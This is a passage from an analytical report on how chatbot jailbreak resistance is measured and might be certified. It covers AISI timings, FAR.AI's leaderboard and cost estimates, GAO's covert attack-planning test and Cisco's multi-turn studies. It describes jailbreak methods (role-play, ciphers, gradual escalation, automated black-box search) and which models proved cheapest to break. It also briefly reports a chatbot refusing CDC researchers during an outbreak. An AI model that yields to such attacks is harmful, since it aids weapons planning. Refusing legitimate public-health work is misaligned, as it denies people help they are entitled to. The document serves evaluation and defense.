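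NIST (2025) credits the joint work with concrete security improvements at both companies, but neither institute was certifying anything. The companies took part voluntarily, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI describes its purpose as informing governments about risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. A tester that helps repair a system is useful to the provider and the public, but it would be partly judging its own work if it then had to pass or fail the result.

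### Expert hours to a jailbreak

AISI reports its results as the time an expert needs to develop a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

In tests concerning biological misuse, an expert took about 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to one leading system. For another, released six months later, an expert had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. AISI calls this a fortyfold increase in effort, but the figure comes from one test on each of two systems that the institute doesn't name, so it doesn't show the progress of a single product.

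In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on these tests at AISI, reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The difference between kinds of harm explains why a company can publish strong results on the same day that users post screenshots of its chatbot misbehaving. A certificate that said only "resistant to jailbreaks" would be false of the model Davies described for most kinds of request other than biological misuse.

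Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023 that bigger models would not solve the problem, and AISI's data support them. In a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, people attacked AI agents built on many models. A model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Davies points out that the trend was slightly positive, but much too weak to explain a fortyfold difference. AISI attributes the big gains to the effort companies put into their defences, such as extra classifiers and training against attacks. The competition tested agents, so its result may not apply exactly to chatbots and biology.

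The number of hours needed to break a system is easy to understand, but Davies himself calls it a pretty rough metric. It depends on the attacker's skill and prior knowledge. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, and an expert who has just broken one system may break a similar one quickly. AISI published the times without stating how much inside access the experts had, which could change the results a great deal. For a certificate, somebody would have to set the testers' qualifications, access and tools in advance and repeat the test with several people, since one expert's time could be unusually short or long by chance.

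The hours above describe systems released up to October 2025, because AISI had not issued a second Trends Report by late October 2026. AISI has kept testing safeguards, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on them. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at AISI reported that automated search with only black-box access can find universal jailbreaks against deployed classifiers. When a program does the searching, an expert's working hours no longer reflect the effort required, and measures such as the number of queries or the price in dollars become more informative.

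### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause. The pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, although CyberScoop conflates the two. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei said that no specific incident had caused the training delay.

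The pause came less than a year after Cunningham and colleagues had called their filters production-grade. The two judgements don't necessarily conflict, because Constitutional Classifiers++ covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while "misuse classifiers" may include filters for other harms, such as hacking. Amodei also referred to more capable models. A filter that is good enough for one model can be too weak for a more capable one, because a successful jailbreak gives the attacker more. A certificate would therefore have to require more resistance as models become more capable.

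Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes how Anthropic had already had to suspend Claude Fable 5 for all customers in June, after a government order that reportedly followed the discovery of a jailbreak. In November the company chose to withhold products it could have sold, which makes its admission that the filters fell short more credible than most company statements about safety. But Amodei's announcement gave no number of hours, success rate or list of harms for the standard the filters had missed, so outsiders will have no way to check whether the new filters meet it when Anthropic resumes general release.

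## FAR.AI's leaderboard and Minimal Standard of July 2026

Anthropic did not publish the standard that its filters had failed to meet, but FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had already proposed one for the whole industry. In July 2026 it released version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, along with a leaderboard that ranks hosted models by how well they resist jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirement, the test and the results. No other publication so far comes as close to providing both a written requirement and a test method.

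The standard covers five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. No known or "readily discoverable" combination of the listed jailbreak techniques should reliably get usable help from the model in any of them. FAR.AI set the level so that providers can meet it with defences that are publicly described and that other companies already use. Meeting the standard therefore doesn't make a model secure, but failing it means that attackers can break the model using methods that other companies already stop.

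A phrase like "readily discoverable" leaves a lot of room for argument, so in practice the test decides what the standard means.

### How the test works

The 67 techniques fall into four groups.

| Group | Techniques | Role in the attack | In the bookshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategies | 23 | Carry the forbidden request | Playing the murderer in old age |
| Augmentations | 21 | Add pressure without carrying the request | Claiming to be the novel's editor |
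| Transforms | 17 | Change the form of the text, or turn it into an image | Morse code |
| Follow-ups | 6 | Send a fixed message after the first reply | Asking for more detail |

An attack combines one core strategy with any number of augmentations, at most one transform, and sometimes a follow-up. That gives more than 100 million valid combinations. Most of the techniques come from papers, code repositories and online forums. FAR.AI rewrote them because providers patch well-known wordings.

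A program drew 1,000 attacks at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. One experienced red-teamer assembled another 500, also spread evenly, using augmentations, transforms and follow-ups that tend to work. The red-teamer didn't tailor these attacks to any particular model.

The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 per domain. Half are technical questions with harmful content but no stated bad intention, and the other half state the harmful aim openly. A jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, drafted most of the requests, and two outside experts rated each technical question. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures can have industrial uses.

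This set is still much cleaner than the older one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. Timm and colleagues asked the four models whether each request was harmful, and 1,439 of the 1,440 answers were yes, counting a blocked question as a yes. They also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

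Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests against four models would have taken 2.16 million queries, or more with follow-ups. To save money, FAR.AI used a funnel with three stages:

1. Each attack faces eight requests per domain. It advances in a domain if it works on at least four of them (50%).
2. The survivors face 24 new requests from that domain and have to succeed on at least 12 (50%).
3. The remaining attacks face all 72 requests from the domain. An attack that works on at least 54 (75%) counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

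The funnel rarely rejects a good attack by chance. One that works on 75% of requests would fail the first stage less than 3% of the time. The final threshold is less precise, since an attack that really works on 70% of such requests would still reach 54 about one time in five.

### Two models with hundreds of jailbreaks and two with none

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three models in the week of 13 July. The counts below include every attack that was universal in at least one domain.

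| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average spent per jailbreak in random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The raw counts understate the effect of expertise because the expert pool was half the size of the random one. The share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% for random attacks to 77% for expert-chosen ones on Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone with this red-teamer's experience would probably need only one or two attempts to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. However, the expert did not find new kinds of weakness. Across the ten pairs of model and domain, expert-chosen attacks did best where random ones also did well (a rank correlation of 0.93).

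Differences in the test settings can't explain why Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so well. In the first stage, they ran at a medium reasoning level, while Grok and Gemini ran at a high one, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

Biology was the exception for the two weaker models, since random search found no universal biology jailbreak on either. The likely reason is that the companies' APIs rejected most plain biology requests before the model wrote anything. Google's API rejected 97% to 100% of them, and SpaceXAI's rejected 81% to 83%. Neither API rejected any of the plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks. Both companies seem to filter biology requests heavily and most other domains very little.

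Defences other than a filter of that kind also work. OpenAI's API rejected only between 0% and 20% of the plain requests about chemistry, explosives, and radiological and nuclear weapons at that point, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in those domains. The resistance presumably came from the model's own refusals or from checks on the reply.

FAR.AI also tested older versions and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. The expert's attacks on Grok 4.3 included ten universal biology jailbreaks, none of which worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

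### What a jailbreak costs

Timm and colleagues calculated the figures of $58 and $278 by dividing what they had spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI's expert hours measure the work of inventing an attack, whereas these figures cover queries but not labour or replacements for suspended accounts. They apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

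An average also says little about the cost of the first success, which is all an attacker needs. If 63 jailbreaks are small variations on one idea, a random search may run for a long time before it hits that idea at all. An appendix therefore estimates the cost for an imaginary attacker who tests attacks one at a time, drops the weak ones early, and stops at the first confirmed universal jailbreak:

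cost = price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried × redundancy

The attacker first tries each attack on eight requests. Attacks that work on at least half of them get a full test of 103 requests, which is enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%, at conventional error rates. If a share s of attacks passes the first check, then

queries per attack = 8 + s × (103 − 8).

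The number of attacks tried is 1 divided by the average chance that an attack passes both checks. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful attacks are all different, and it grows as they share more techniques.

Suppose a query costs 2 cents, 10% of attacks pass the first check, 2% pass both, and the redundancy factor is 2. The attacker needs 50 attacks at 17.5 queries each, so the cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35.

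With the real data, the estimated cost of breaking Grok 4.5 ranges from $102 for chemistry to $206 for cyberattacks, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from $307 to $581, leaving out biology. An attacker who skips the first check would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions widely, and Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

The ranking of domains is less stable. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls cyberattacks Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the appendix they are the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains. The reversal may arise because the $24 is a simple average, which is low whenever there are many successes, while the appendix discounts successes that resemble each other. A buyer could use these figures to compare models but shouldn't read them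 as prices.

### What it means to find nothing

Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks doesn't prove that no attack would work. The usual way to express the remaining doubt is a 95% confidence interval, and for zero successes in n tries the Wilson method puts its upper end at

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For n = 1,000 this is 3.84 / 1,003.84, or 0.38%. If 0.38% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, a random draw of 1,000 would miss all of them about 2% of the time. In a space of 100 million combinations, 0.38% is about 380,000 working jailbreaks. The true number may well be zero, but the random search alone isn't enough to tell.

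More testing narrows the interval slowly. To bring the upper end down to 0.01%, FAR.AI would need to run about 38,000 random attacks without a success, and 0.01% of 100 million is still 10,000 jailbreaks. A certifier could state such a limit but couldn't honestly claim that there would be no jailbreaks.

The 500 expert-chosen attacks are probably better evidence than the 1,000 random ones, although they can't give an interval for the whole space because the expert didn't draw them at random. On Grok 4.5, the expert-chosen attacks succeeded about 12 times as often as the random ones. None of the 500 worked on Claude Fable 5, which on its own allows a success rate of up to 0.76% for expert-chosen attacks. If expert choice raised the success rate by the same factor there, this result would suggest that at most about 0.06% of random combinations work. Nobody knows whether it does, since the choices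 that work on a weakly defended model may be useless against a strong one.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates with 95% confidence that finding one this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200. The claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" rests on this figure, which looks less reliable than the counts. The calculation uses the cost formula and assumes about three successes, roughly the most compatible with having observed none. The formula starts from each model's own price per query, yet the same $14,200 appears for every model and domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5.

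The bound is also the same whether or not the attacker screens out weak attacks first. If nearly every attack on Claude Fable 5 fails on the first eight requests, screening should cut the queries per attack from 103 to little more than eight. By the formula, that would lower the bound to around $1,100. Timm and colleagues don't explain why it stays at $14,200. A bound of $1,100 would still be higher than any comparable estimate for Grok or Gemini, but the gap the test can demonstrate would be closer to tenfold than a hundredfold. The bound also applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

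### The automated judge and its errors

There were several hundred thousand replies, too many to read by hand, so FAR.AI had GPT-5.4-mini score each one three times, with a different question each time. It rated how far the reply complied with the request, how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. A reply counted as a success only if the first two scores each reached 0.75 and the third reached 0.5. This test is much stricter than the refusal-phrase check that inflated the success rate in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

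Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 replies by hand. The automated judge's labels matched theirs on 89.0% of the replies. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

The missed successes matter more than they seem to, because an attack has to reach a measured rate of 75%. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes at random, an attack that really works on 90% of requests will score only about 69%:

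0.90 × 0.764 + 0.10 × 0.023 = 0.69

To score 75%, the attack would have to work on about 98% of requests. The counts of 63 and 18 are therefore probably too low, perhaps by a lot.

The judge's miss rate is highest for biology, at 33%. An attack that got a harmful answer to every biology request would score about 67% on average and reach the threshold only about one time in twelve. The judge may therefore partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks. However, the miss rate comes from only 60 biology replies, and the real effect is likely smaller because the judge probably overlooks borderline answers more often than clear ones. It did recognise ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3.

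False alarms hardly affect the results. At 2.3%, they could never carry a useless attack to 54 successes out of 72.

The 89.0% figure slightly overstates agreement. Agreement was initially 86.0%. FAR.AI then had reviewers re-examine the 84 disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts, and they agreed with the automated judge in 18 of them. FAR.AI didn't re-examine the cases where the person and the judge had agreed, so the review could only raise the figure.

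The 600 replies also came from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, so FAR.AI never validated the judge on three of the four models in its headline results. The review found no real jailbreaks in the 200 replies from the Claude and GPT models, so FAR.AI could not estimate how often the judge misses jailbreaks on those models. If the judge misses a quarter of all successes, a few universal jailbreaks near the threshold might go uncounted, but hardly several hundred, so the gap between the two pairs of models is real.

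### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and on topic, but not whether they were correct. A jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, as Cunningham and colleagues found with attacks on Anthropic's older filters. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this loss and introduced a way to measure it.

It is hard to grade a bomb design, and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted version of the model to compare it with. Nikolić and colleagues got around both problems by making models refuse harmless subjects, namely mathematics and multiple-choice biology, where anyone can look up the right answer. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers:

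jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy counts only replies in which the chatbot did not refuse. If the bookshop's chatbot correctly names the murderer in 80% of novels when allowed to, and in 60% when a customer has tricked it, the tax is 25%.

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack. The worst reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while some others barely reduced it. An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose own safety training made it refuse arithmetic problems about bombs or drugs, lost up to 26% of its accuracy under attacks that nearly always got an answer. Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, the largest didn't lose less accuracy than the others.

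*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, came to the opposite conclusion from that last finding, which was good news for defenders because it suggested that better models would still perform poorly when jailbroken. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty hunters and professional red-teamers, to five Claude models and asked harmless science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which partly explains the difference, because stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't.

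The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. The largest losses in 2025 came from attacks in which a second language model rewrites the question, which can garble it. Zhu and colleagues used only fixed templates. They also changed the thinking effort along with the model, so not all of the improvement comes from the model itself. The size of the jailbreak tax seems to depend as much on the attack and the task as on the model's capability.

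Timm and colleagues overstate the 2026 study's findings when they cite it as showing that the tax "disappears" as models improve. The average loss across all five models was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training, jailbreaks reduced its performance on an agentic task by 40%. Zhu and colleagues also studied only Claude, so nobody has measured the tax for the jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's attacks are templates too, which suggests a modest tax. For safety assessments, Zhu and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a provider shouldn't count on the tax unless it has measured it for the particular model, attack and task.

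### What the standard leaves out

The most important omission is adaptive attacks. All 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks were static, even those with follow-ups. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the team left adaptive attacks out on purpose, so the result should be read as a minimum. Adaptive attacks cost more to run, and FAR.AI plans to cover them in later versions.

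Zhu and colleagues ran AISI's automated search from February 2026, which needs only black-box access, against the filters Anthropic was using at the time. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filters on three Claude models and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Claude Fable 5 wasn't among them, and Anthropic may have improved its filters since. But a provider could pass the Minimal Standard and still be vulnerable to this kind of attack. The test also doesn't cover long conversations, where the attacker can change course at every turn.

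FAR.AI ran all its tests through the companies' APIs. An API customer can write the system prompt and invent earlier turns of the conversation, and some of the listed techniques use this. Someone typing into an app can't do either, and the app may have different filters, so the results don't show how well the Grok or Gemini app resists jailbreaks.

The test also contains no harmless requests. Anthropic's API rejected all 360 plain harmful requests before Claude Fable 5 could answer, which is the right outcome, but a filter that blocked every chemistry request would have produced the same result. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched on 1 December, that combines four public evaluations with a new one on common jailbreak techniques. Models score higher on it for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

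The standard also doesn't grade severity, so every universal jailbreak counts the same. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating modelled on the scores that security teams give to software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating considers how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use. FAR.AI's test has rough measures of breadth and ease, but it would need to check whether the answers are correct to measure capability.

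A certifier could directly use the test's method of drawing attacks from a large pool. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report, and they could train their models against the attacks in it, as OpenAI may have done with the role-play prompt that Chen and colleagues used. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so FAR.AI can draw a new 1,000 for the next round and expect almost no overlap. The provider would have to defend against the techniques, not just particular prompts.

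It is less clear whether FAR.AI itself could act as the certifier. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, describes FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, as testing models for frontier developers before release. This gives FAR.AI experience that few others have, but a certifier would have to disclose such work and keep it separate from its verdicts. FAR.AI doesn't claim the role. The launch post says a clean result is "not a certificate of safety", though it suggests governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems.

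### AILuminate and newer models

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has its own jailbreak test for much the same readers, including auditors and standards bodies. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents the test's main measure, the Resilience Gap, which is a system's safety score in ordinary use minus its score under attack. If the bookshop's chatbot keeps the secret in 95% of ordinary conversations and 80% of attempted jailbreaks, its gap is 15 points.

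The gap between a model's safety in ordinary use and under attack separates the effect of the jailbreak from failures that happen without one, which a plain attack success rate doesn't do. But the gap isn't enough on its own, because a chatbot that fulfils every forbidden request without a jailbreak has a gap of zero. All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse under attack than in ordinary use. On the text-only version, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades three systems "Very Good" and none "Excellent".

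A buyer can't do much with these grades, because MLCommons removed the names of the systems. FAR.AI's results are more useful here because they show which company has the problem. MLCommons also says its automated judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions, and its benchmark covers only single messages in English. Like FAR.AI, MLCommons keeps the attacks private.

AILuminate has gone further towards formal certification. Its white paper, also from MLCommons, links the benchmark's results to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and describes a minimal set of documents for auditors. Companies can already be certified under that standard, but the certificate covers their management procedures and doesn't guarantee that a chatbot resists jailbreaks. MLCommons planned version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark for the first quarter of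 2026, but in June its website still listed version 0.5, a draft.

FAR.AI's published results cover the models available in July 2026, and the companies have since released newer ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes some of these and reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both added in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the first and 12 on the second. A single success is a much lower threshold than FAR.AI's 54 out of 72, so these figures can't show whether either model would meet the Minimal Standard.

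## Two outside tests of 2026: the US Government Accountability Office and Cisco

FAR.AI's attacks followed a script, whatever the chatbot replied. In two other outside tests in 2026, the attacker could respond to a refusal by trying something else. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covertly tested four chatbots this way. Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security, ran thousands of these attacks on 15 models.

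### GAO's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercially available AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes tests from the spring of that year. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms as of April 2026. It randomly assigned each platform one scenario and a letter from A to D, and published the results under those letters.

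Each of the four chatbots took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that GAO considered viable. Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account during the process, but GAO got around these safeguards with common techniques.

Because the test was covert, GAO faced much the same service as a real attacker would, including account enforcement. Safeguards triggered on all four platforms, but GAO still got its plan each time, so how often safeguards trigger is a poor measure of whether they stop anyone.

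GAO also checked the answers, which neither Deng and colleagues nor FAR.AI did. Its investigators did their own research and surveillance and, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that they found mistakes, such as misplaced roads in one case and an overlooked obstacle in another. GAO still judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Experts had helped GAO decide which parts of the plans it could check safely, so its judgment of the other parts presumably relies on expert opinion.

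### The companies' replies

Anthropic wrote that it could not verify GAO's findings, but did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI said it works to improve safety with each release. All four told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

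Outsiders can't repeat the test to check this, because GAO redacted the model information and specific results to prevent misuse. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. In July, FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini but not for Claude or GPT, which suggests any improvement was uneven.

FAR.AI's clean results for Claude and GPT don't contradict GAO's, even apart from the different dates. FAR.AI looked for a fixed attack that works on most requests, whereas GAO needed only one plan and could keep adjusting its approach. A physical attack on the grid also falls outside the five domains of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. Neither of GAO's scenarios involves the kinds of weapon that Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to cover, so GAO may have been testing where defences were weaker.

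### What four successes can show

GAO ran the test once per platform. If all four platforms had the same chance p of giving testers like these a viable plan within 12 hours, the probability that all four would do so is p⁴. This is below 5% if p is less than about 47%, so such safety failures were probably not rare. But each platform has only one result, which at the same confidence level rules out only chances below 5% for that platform.

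The random assignment kept GAO from choosing the easier scenario for a particular company. But each platform faced only one scenario, so the results don't make the platforms comparable. If platform A's plan was more detailed than platform C's, the reason could be the chatbot, the scenario or luck. Even a valid comparison wouldn't help a buyer who doesn't know which company each letter stands for.

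### Added risk over existing sources

A jailbroken answer may tell an attacker nothing that a library or search engine wouldn't. The added risk of a chatbot is the difference it makes:

added risk = chance of success with the chatbot − chance of success with other sources only

The bookshop's chatbot keeps the endings of novels secret, but reviewers give many of them away online. Suppose 20 customers have half an hour to identify the murderer in a novel using only the web, and 12 succeed. Another 20 may also use the chatbot, and 15 succeed, all by jailbreaking it. The jailbreak worked for 75% of the second group, but the added risk is 15 percentage points, because 60% of the first group succeeded without the chatbot. That figure is uncertain with so few customers. The bookshop would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

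On its summary page, GAO says that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This is a plausible reason to worry, because saving weeks of work might let people carry out attacks they would otherwise have abandoned, and it leaves the police less time to notice the preparations. But GAO had no comparison group that worked without AI, so the weeks or months are an estimate, and nobody knows how good a plan its investigators would have made with a search engine in the same 12 hours.

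ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but again not whether they could have planned the shootings without them.

The result of a comparison would also depend on what counts as another source. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open-weight model to draft most of its harmful requests, and an attacker could do the same. If the comparison group may use such models, a hosted chatbot adds risk only to the extent that it is more capable or easier to use than they are. A certifier would have to decide whether to allow them before measuring anything, and a provider would have an interest in that decision.

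The finding that the information wasn't new also matters for filters. If the danger comes from combining public facts, a filter that looks for forbidden facts may find none. Glukhov and colleagues similarly argue that a user can request the harmless parts of a forbidden answer separately.

### Single messages and conversations

GAO's four tests can't show how much an attacker gains by continuing after a refusal. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tried to measure this for Cisco on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI). In the single-turn test, the attacker sent one message and the researchers judged the reply. Each model received 2,006 such messages. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt during a conversation, for instance by rephrasing a refused request or escalating gradually. Across all the models, Cisco ran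 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations.

The table shows attack success rates for nine of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15 | 88.30 |
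| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning differed by only two messages out of 2,006 in the single-turn test. In the multi-turn test, they had the lowest and the highest attack success rates of all 15 models. The ranking of OpenAI's models also changed between the tests. GPT-5.4 did worse in the multi-turn test than its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, which had attack success rates of about 12%.

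The choice of model mattered much more than the attacker's strategy. Averaged over the models, success rates ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each strategy, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 percentage points.

The two Grok rows are the study's cleanest comparison because they show the same model with one setting changed. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the multi-turn attack success rate, which is a good reason for a certificate to specify the reasoning level.

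### What the gap measures

The single-message and conversation tests probably used different requests or attacks, so letting the attacker continue may not fully explain the rise from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Attacks on all three Nova models succeeded 26 to 35 percentage points less often in conversations than in single messages. A competent attacker with the same requests shouldn't do worse when given more turns, because they can always begin with the message that would have worked on its own.

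Conley and Chang report that hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest single-turn success rates. In the multi-turn test, murder had the highest rate, at 61%, and the other high-scoring categories included branded content and attempts to extract the system prompt. Neither overall rate measures how often a model gives dangerous help, because swearing on request can count as a failure just as helping to plan a killing does.

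The multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, and each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. A persistent attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is better measured by the share of conversations with at least one success. For GPT-5.4, that share would be about 74% if the attacks succeeded independently of each other, but only about 25% if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together.

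Attacks in the same conversation probably influence each other, which makes the results less precise. With about 466 attacks per model, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 would be about 4 percentage points if the attacks were independent, but closer to 9 if each of its roughly 97 conversations counted as one observation. The large differences in the table hold even with the wider margin, but the five Claude models ranged from 11% to 16%, so their order may be due to chance.

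Conley and Chang acknowledge several other limits. They chose prompts partly for their effectiveness, and took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them. They tested models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so the rates don't describe the ChatGPT or Gemini app. GAO tested the finished services, but only once each.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. Cisco (2026) presents an automated framework that plans, carries out and judges attacks on AI systems, along with protections for companies that use them. A finding that no model is safe on its own supports the case for buying such protection. This is a reason to want an outside check on the prompts and labels, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

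According to Cybersecurity Dive, Conley and Chang had found in November 2025 that open-weight models were two to ten times as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as to single-turn ones, and they wrote that the pattern "holds in closed ones". GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 fit the pattern, as they were nine and five times as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, but the Nova models were more vulnerable to single-turn attacks.

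They recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. The rule would flag eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. Like MLCommons' Resilience Gap, it would miss a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests. They also propose publishing success rates for each strategy with every release, which would be more useful to a certifier.

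### The July test on biology

In July, Cisco applied the same idea to biological weapons. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Cisco's researchers got information about these weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Chang, who heads Cisco's AI threat research, said that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough.

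The article gives success rates of 8% to 88%, and its headline applies the higher figure to bioweapon queries. The May study has the same range, but it covered all kinds of request. The 88% is the overall rate for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, not the rate for biology. "Information about biological weapons" could also mean anything from textbook history to practical help, so the test provides little evidence about added risk without an assessment of how useful the answers were.

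The Next Web also reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Neither Cisco's success rates nor GAO's test measures over-refusal of this kind.

### Specifying the attacker

If a standard allowed an attack success rate of at most 5%, at least seven of the 15 models would pass Cisco's single-turn test, including GPT-5.4 and all five Claude models, but none would pass the multi-turn test. Unless the standard also fixed the number of turns, whoever designs the test could determine the result.

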